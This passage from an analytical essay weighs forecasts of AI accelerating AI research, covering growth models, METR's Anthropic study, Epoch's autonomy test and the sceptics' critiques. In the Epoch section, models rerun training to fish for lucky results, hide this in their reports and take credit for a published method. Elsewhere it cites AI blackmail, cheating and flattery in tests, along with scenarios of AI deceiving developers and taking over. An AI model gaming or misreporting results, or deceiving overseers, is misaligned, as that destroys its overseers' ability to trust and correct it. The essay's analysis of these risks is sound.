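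Suppose models can do tasks that take a person ten hours, and a forecaster wants to know when they will manage 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. The horizon has to grow 200-fold, which takes four and a half years at the old pace and a little over two at the new one. Errors in the starting point matter less than the choice of pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the new pace, that error would shift the date by only about four months.

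The harder problem is that the pace changes. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable part of developers' spending on computing power. Other forecasters, using similar data, expected the pace to rise because AI was beginning to do AI research. Choosing between these forecasts requires an account of what drives the pace.

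### A model of AI improving AI

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the supply of computers stays fixed, and that the growth rate of S, meaning its percentage growth per month, is proportional to S^d:

(1/S) × dS/dt = k × S^d,

where k is a constant. The time that software takes to get from S to 2S is then

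(1 − 2^(−d)) / (k × d × S^d).

Starting from 2S instead of S multiplies this time by 2^(−d), so each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. In Solomonoff's calculation d is 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each doubling also needs twice as much research as the last, d is 0 and the pace never changes. Values of d much closer to 0 still make a large difference, as the following table shows for a first doubling of six months.

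| d | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 21 months | 121 months |

With d at 0.2, even an endless series of doublings takes only about 46 months in total, including the first. Software can't become infinitely good in 46 months, so some limit missing from the model must stop the process earlier. The model might describe the first several doublings well, but it can't be used to predict where they end. With d at −0.2, AI still improves AI and progress never stops, but it keeps slowing down.

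d depends on returns to research, or how much AI improves for each added unit of research effort. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the software doing the research is twice as good. If it therefore does twice as much research per month, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last, which equals 2^(−d) when d = 1 − 1/r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 (r = 1.25 gives d = 0.2) and slows down if r is below 1 (r = 0.83 gives d = −0.2).

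MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In the model, AI research could speed up this much if returns were high enough to make d positive, or if automation greatly increased the pace at the start, even if progress slowed afterwards. With d at −0.2, ten doublings would take 20 months if the first took one month instead of six. A forecaster can therefore expect a period of very fast progress without expecting an intelligence explosion.

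The model also includes labour as the only input to research, although AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments on computers. Economists often combine two such inputs with the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which output is labour^a × (computing power)^(1 − a). Doubling labour alone then produces only 2^a times as much research, and d falls to a − 1/r. If labour and computing power matter equally, a is ½, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. With r at 1.25, d would be −0.3.

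Better software might make experiments cheaper and so recover part of the loss, and in practice companies keep buying more chips. But nobody can read *a* or *r* off a chart of past progress, and both may change once AI does most of the research. Thorstad and others also doubt that growth could stay so fast for long.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

AI companies already use AI in their research, so an investigator with enough access can look for the beginning of such a feedback loop. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and the use of AI.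 Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this estimate, Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

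The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed except for a single jump with the release of a model called Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

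METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but its researchers heard of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

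Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other people argue for a different interpretation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding for a forecaster, but the public has to take it on trust because Anthropic also redacted details of possible bottlenecks.

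The tests are another weak point. They consist of well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far higher scores carry over to broader abilities. Models are also getting close to full marks on many of the tests. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

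The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

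METR thought that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the factor than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Cotra thinks the company has crossed the factor-of-two threshold, while Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. All three had broadly similar numbers. A threshold is easy to check when the result is far above or below it, but here the measurement uncertainty is much larger than the distance to the threshold.

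### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra works at METR, but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the redacted evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better software. Growth in compute has not sped up, so software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to between 2.5 and 3 times its old rate. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
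2. Software progress requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must have increased by the square of the gain, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace takes more labour as time goes on. After several months of faster progress, the increase must be larger still, perhaps about tenfold.

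The range in the first step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. If software and compute each supplied half, the rate of software progress has to triple for the total rate to double, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If software supplied two-thirds, its rate has to rise to only 2.5 times the old one.

The squaring in the second step comes from the Cobb–Douglas formula with a at ½, and the answer is very sensitive to this choice. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, labour must have increased about sixfold with a at ½. The required increase is less than fourfold if labour matters more, with a at 0.7, and about 21-fold if it matters less, with a at 0.3.

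The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If researchers had already been getting everything they could out of their experiments, no amount of extra labour would have doubled the pace. In that case, either AI did not cause most of the acceleration, or it helped in some way other than adding labour, such as by reducing the computing power each experiment needed.

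Cotra starts from a doubled pace, but METR's own range is wide. With equal shares for software and compute, and a = ½, an overall pace 1.4 times the old one implies about 3 times as much labour. A pace 1.1 times the old one implies 1.4 times as much labour, and a pace 2.9 times the old one implies 23 times as much. These figures leave out the third step and assume AI caused the whole acceleration. Tenfold is a reasonable central guess under Cotra's assumptions, though she calls it very uncertain.

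She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the increase from internal models at about twelvefold. METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In May 2026 it reviewed a survey of Anthropic employees about their use of AI and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get (METR, 2026). Records of work done aren't a simple substitute for these reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued that coding agents had therefore more than doubled what a researcher could get done, a large effect but far less than eightfold.

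A tenfold increase in Cotra's sense is more than a company could get by hiring ten times as many people, since large teams waste effort on coordination. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. If that is roughly right, and if better AI then speeds up the researchers even more, she says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's study did not measure whether the acceleration compounds in this way.

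### The forecasts of November 2026

The growth in test scores is the only measurement in this argument. The 80% share is METR's judgement, and the tenfold increase in labour comes from a formula. Every date for superhuman AI comes from extending a trend beyond the range of the data.

Even extrapolating one year ahead can give very different forecasts. Besides the factor of 1.7 for November 2026, Lifland and colleagues consider the possibility that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. If both figures are right, the gain from AI rose from 20% to 70% in six months. If it kept rising by 50 percentage points every six months, progress would be 2.7 times as fast as the historical rate by November 2027. If it instead kept multiplying by 3.5 every six months, which fits the two figures equally well, progress would be nearly ten times as fast.

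Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| What they extended or adjusted | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI increases their labour, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
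| The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation | late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, limited to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out the feedback loop. The straight-line forecast of research taste assumes that automation won't speed up progress any further, and it still gives 2027. Someone who thinks d is negative can therefore accept much of the update, which comes largely from the faster pace METR found. By contrast, Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements alone can drive an explosion, which requires a positive d.

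The six rows are less independent than they look. The mid-2028 date and one of the two dates from the capabilities index are based on staff reports, which Lifland and colleagues warn may be too optimistic. Most of the others use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. If METR's figure turned out to be 1.4, several of the forecasts would change together. All of the methods also need an estimate of how much AI must improve before it can do without human researchers, which no trend line provides.

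The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model after the forecasters discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's finding. Before the report, the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, so more than 96% of its simulated futures would be discarded. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates. This procedure corrects the model's settings but keeps its structure. METR's unexpected finding was evidence that something in the model was wrong, but Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about what.

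They forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They estimated that AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario several of them had published in 2025. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa had described a simpler version of their model, with eight parameters, that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. These forecasts are for different milestones, but their dates moved by years within months.

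Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already said that evidence about the size of the speed-up could bring the two sides closer together, since a much higher figure than expected would substantially shorten its author's timelines. It is reasonable to change a forecast after such a result, but a forecast that moves by a year or more because of one report could move back if the next report gives a lower number.

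Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His reason was that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen, which the model of AI improving AI supports.

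The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

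Christiano reasons that automation is rapidly increasing both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The model relies on the same mechanism, but the one-in-three figure is an expert's judgement that nobody can derive from METR's data. The forecast's deadline is November 2027. If that date passes with no slowdown and no superintelligence, the forecast will have lost only a little credibility, because Christiano thought that outcome twice as likely as the alternative.

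### How well AI does research on its own

The forecasts for 2027 require AI to replace researchers, not just help them, and AI looks less advanced in tests where it works alone than in METR's figure for the whole company. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. The results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing it. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no access to the internet.

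Neither method came close to matching the human one. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods after similar elapsed time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

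Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A researcher using such an assistant would have to check all its work, which would reduce the time it saved.

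Epoch then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also started building the method but stopped after several bad results. Neither model scored as well as the published method. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still scored lower than the original method, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

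This is only one task, and the standard was high because Epoch chose a method that worked, as journals and conferences mostly do. Many human researchers with the same budget and no colleagues might also fail to invent something as good, so a human comparison group would make the test more informative. The test also didn't use the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff use, and Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

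A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the index behind METR's estimate, doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

These failures are compatible with a very large speed-up. Suppose AI could do 90% of a researcher's work instantly and none of the remaining 10%. The researcher would finish a project in a tenth of the time, equivalent to a tenfold increase in labour, but the AI would fail any test that required it to do the whole project. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI was probably speeding up progress a great deal but was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own.

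The same arithmetic shows how uncertain the next stage is. If people still had to do that last tenth at their usual speed, the increase could never exceed tenfold, however good AI became at the rest. If AI took over nine-tenths of what was left, the increase would reach a hundredfold. Forecasters who extend the trend in staff reports in effect assume that the human share will keep shrinking at a steady rate. Judging by the Epoch test, that share includes finding ideas that work, carrying them through, and noticing false results. Owen and Bye plan to expand the test and repeat it on later models.

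## The view that these predictions rest on theory nobody has tested

Every date in the forecasts of November 2026 comes from extending a trend past the data, so it needs a theory about why the trend will continue. Sceptics complain that nobody has good evidence for the growth these theories assume, that the theories are compatible with anything we might observe today, and that nobody can usefully think so far ahead. These complaints need separate answers, because a theory may be easy to test even if it has little evidence behind it, and may be true even if nobody can test it.

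### Growth that has to last

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the most detailed case against the growth assumptions. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then improve itself faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most advocates have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

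Very fast growth often slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted past figures to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Thorstad concludes that people who predict an intelligence explosion need reasons to think today's rapid growth will last while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude. Because growth of that kind is so unusual, he starts with a low probability for an intelligence explosion and asks for strong evidence. He also gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

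Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. The research needed to keep doubling the capacity of computer chips every two years rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

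The chip figures are compatible with accelerating progress. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so if the difficulty rose steadily, each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If AI did the research, and each doubling of capacity let it do twice as much, the next doubling would take 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the last. Progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. In the earlier model, *r* would be about 5, far above 1, the point where progress starts to accelerate.

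That calculation assumes that twice the capacity means twice the research, and most of Thorstad's other arguments give reasons to doubt this. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and building better hardware involves mines, factories and power stations that nobody can suddenly make thousands of times more efficient. Hardware also has physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide when he wrote, and pushing more energy through a chip overheats it.

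METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. This suggests that neither harder ideas nor slow parts of the process have yet kept AI research from speeding up. The finding doesn't affect the argument about physical limits, which matter most after much more growth, and one year of acceleration is weak evidence about growth through several orders of magnitude.

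The remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Vinge's imaginary analyst in 2050 made much the same point with "Murphy's Counterpoint".

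However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. A chess rating rises by 400 points each time a player's ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent is multiplied by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio.

Thorstad asked opponents for a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had supplied one. METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every few months, is now a candidate. But nobody has shown that an AI with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion depends on that relationship.

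### The answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. As evidence, he said that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, could determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could drop intelligence and refer only to design ability, but it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that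 his advantage over the average person was small.

These objections succeed and leave the thesis with very little support in Chalmers's article. METR's result is better evidence than Turing's career because it concerns AI that helps design AI. But it too comes from one short period, so it doesn't show that returns will stay high.

Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses a simple formula:

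rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each added unit of intelligence requires. An intelligence explosion follows if optimisation power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough.

Thorstad thinks that three of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance are plausible but support only limited gains: engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, give AI more to read, or run it on more hardware. Bostrom's example of the second was an AI that absorbs the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Developers have since trained models on comparable amounts of text. The models improved enormously, but no superintelligence suddenly appeared,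 so the evidence favours Thorstad on this point. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that AI might start improving quickly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad thinks these two reasons restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also appealed to history. He asked readers to suppose that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Each doubling would then add twice as many units of capacity as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance would halve every time capacity doubled. If the system then started supplying the effort itself, in proportion to its capacity, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's explosion.

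Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, because research on chips had to increase eighteenfold. This is true, but capacity rose about two-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. His objection therefore also depends on his other premise, that intelligence lags far behind hardware. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds just one unit of intelligence. Each unit then takes about 15% more research than the last, and a system whose design ability rose in proportion to its intelligence would eventually slow down. Whether Bostrom's formula gives an explosion thus depends on how hardware, intelligence and design ability are related, which nobody has measured over the necessary range.

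If Thorstad is right, nobody should be confident that there will be an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't claim that one is physically impossible. AI could still become superhuman through steady growth. Several of the forecasts for 2027 leave out the feedback loop, so someone could accept his whole argument and still believe them. His argument matters more for predictions about what happens next, because slower growth would give rival developers and governments more time to react.

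### A theory that forbids nothing

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and say their critics accuse them of destroying the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

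Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that evidence supports. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. But they call a theory of how AI learns "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, so that nobody can test it on earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict the rise of language models, or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, but have always maintained that the new evidence was compatible with their theory.

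The book's online appendix does offer evidence about existing systems. It lists cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks or flattered users excessively, and in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say alien drives would produce such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is recognisably human and rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat chatbots' friendly behaviour as very weak evidence because developers train them to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison relies on our long experience of coworkers, hardly any of whom are poisoners, and we have no such experience of superhuman AI.

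The two kinds of evidence should still be treated consistently. If bad behaviour makes a theory more probable, its absence must make the theory less probable, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the theory of alien drives starts with a 50% probability, and a certain kind of misbehaviour has a 20% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing the misbehaviour raises the theory's probability to 67%, and not seeing it lowers it to 47%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give good behaviour little weight, but they have to give it some if they cite bad behaviour as evidence for the theory.

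Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent. They write that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems to be caught plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory does predict something about present systems, and the objection should be that the evidence counts against it, not that it is unfalsifiable. That would be a stronger objection, but it requires an argument that systems with alien drives would already be plotting and that people would notice.

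### Extending a pattern is also a theory

Yudkowsky had answered the general charge a year and a half earlier in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. He imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The spokesperson says that expecting the same again is pure observation, while talk of fraud is speculation about things nobody can see. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has observed the next two years either, and that predicting the scheme will continue requires a theory connecting the past to the future, just as predicting its collapse does.

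The spokesperson also complains that nothing can refute the accusation, because the sceptic cannot say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. Yudkowsky replies that it is convenient for a belief to be easy to refute, but this doesn't make the belief more likely to be true. A single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads, but not the claim that it is fair. That is no reason to assume that every coin you pick up always lands heads.

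He imagines AI systems that are at first too simple to consider deceiving anyone, and later intelligent enough to know what their developers want to see and to show it to them. Good behaviour from the simple systems would be a poor guide to what the later ones would do once they expected to win. One reader, in a review on the same page as the essay, could find nobody who had made the spokesperson's argument about AI in 2024. Barnett and colleagues come closer to it when they point to millions of safe conversations a day, but they also give a theory. They argue that training directly adjusts every connection in a network, as learning does in a brain, so what a system learns to care about should follow quite predictably from what people train it on.

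Bernard Madoff's fraud shows what is right in each position. His clients received steady returns for decades, until December 2008, when the financial crisis led them to ask for more money than he had. The analyst Harry Markopolos had been warning regulators about the fund since 2000, but he couldn't say when it would fail. For those eight years, people who predicted another good month were more precise than he was and almost always right. As Yudkowsky would expect, their record was almost worthless as evidence that the fund was honest, because a fraud would also have paid out until conditions changed.

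But Markopolos's theory also had a consequence that people could check at the time, which is what Barnett and colleagues ask for. Madoff claimed to protect his clients' money with options on a stock index, and Markopolos calculated that not enough of those options existed. If he had said only that good returns were compatible with fraud, he would have had no more reason to accuse Madoff than to accuse any other successful fund manager.

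A theory that conditions will change is therefore more credible if it also explains something besides the pattern it predicts will break. The same standard applies to optimists. The theory that developers get what they train for conflicts with the behavior of the agent described earlier, which learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Defenders of the theory can say that language models learn differently, but they then have to explain why superhuman systems will resemble language models in this respect.

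Yudkowsky and Soares also think the decisive test can't take place safely, because the methods engineers use to correct AIs too weak to resist must then work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between these two levels of power. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If AI systems pass through that range slowly, rather than in weeks, people can observe and correct problems, and the theory will face many tests instead of few. How testable the theory is therefore depends partly on the growth rates that Thorstad disputes.

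If the charge of unfalsifiability is right, Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim that past observations support their theory, and its probability depends on how good their other arguments are. The theory could still be true. A prediction that people can't test until it is too late to act is inconvenient, as is one without a date, but some real dangers can only be predicted in this way.

### Foreseeing computers from the age of steam

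The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of this effort is premature. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution. It would have been useful then to think about what an industrial world would be like, but "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They likewise describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it.

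Narayanan and Kapoor base the comparison on their view of how technology spreads. Developers must turn a new method into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too, even if AI methods improve quickly, so they think there will be time to look further ahead later.

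Whether foresight is futile depends on how far away the event is. In the 1770s, nobody could have said much about computers, but by the 1830s Charles Babbage was designing a general-purpose mechanical one, and in the 1940s engineers built electronic ones. Advice not to try predicting the effects of computers would have been sound in 1770 but bad by 1940. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they need not look further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff". The complaint that foresight is futile therefore assumes much of what Thorstad argues for, so it can't be an extra reason to reject a fast takeoff.

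The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years. It also argues that preparation could be worthwhile even if that takes much longer. Industrialisation and electrification were perhaps 50 to 100 years apart, and people now wish that work on climate change, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage had started decades ago. These examples show that early action can help when people already understand the problem. They are weaker support for acting on a problem whose form nobody knows, which is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

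The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits success in such tasks and people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit would be at the human level, because the best forecasters have improved several times since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in a September 2025 guide to their essay. They said that better data and tools produced such gains, and that people can keep using them.

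This prediction is valuable because it could be proved wrong, but it has to specify which tools the people may use. If they can use the best AI, then AI working alone can hardly beat them by much, and the prediction is almost impossible to refute.

The guide also explains why its authors offer no scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already expect AI to transform the world by some date, and they emphasise that human choices could lead to very different futures. They did say that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They also wrote that a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt their view, because the view concerns AI's effects on society, not how fast AI improves. News about capabilities therefore can't easily refute their view, though a sudden change in employment or economic output could.

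Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow that self-improving AI could prove them wrong. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation and the need for experiments on people. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement. According to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

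Narayanan doesn't think this has begun. After Anthropic later published a chart of how much of its research AI leads, he warned against jumping from delegating tasks to automating them, and from there to automating whole processes, faster progress, self-improvement and finally an intelligence explosion. His main precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck.

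METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has reached the stage of faster progress, but METR did not measure whether the gains compound. Narayanan thinks that people could lose control once AI develops AI without them, and that regulating this closed loop would be better than limiting computing power. He now agrees with the AI Futures Project about which development would matter most, but he doubts that it is close.

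If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about foresight, detailed stories about a world with superintelligence are nearly worthless, but predictions that superintelligence will arrive may still have value. Someone in 1770 who couldn't describe a computer might have had good reasons to think that machines would one day do arithmetic.

### Who has to prove what

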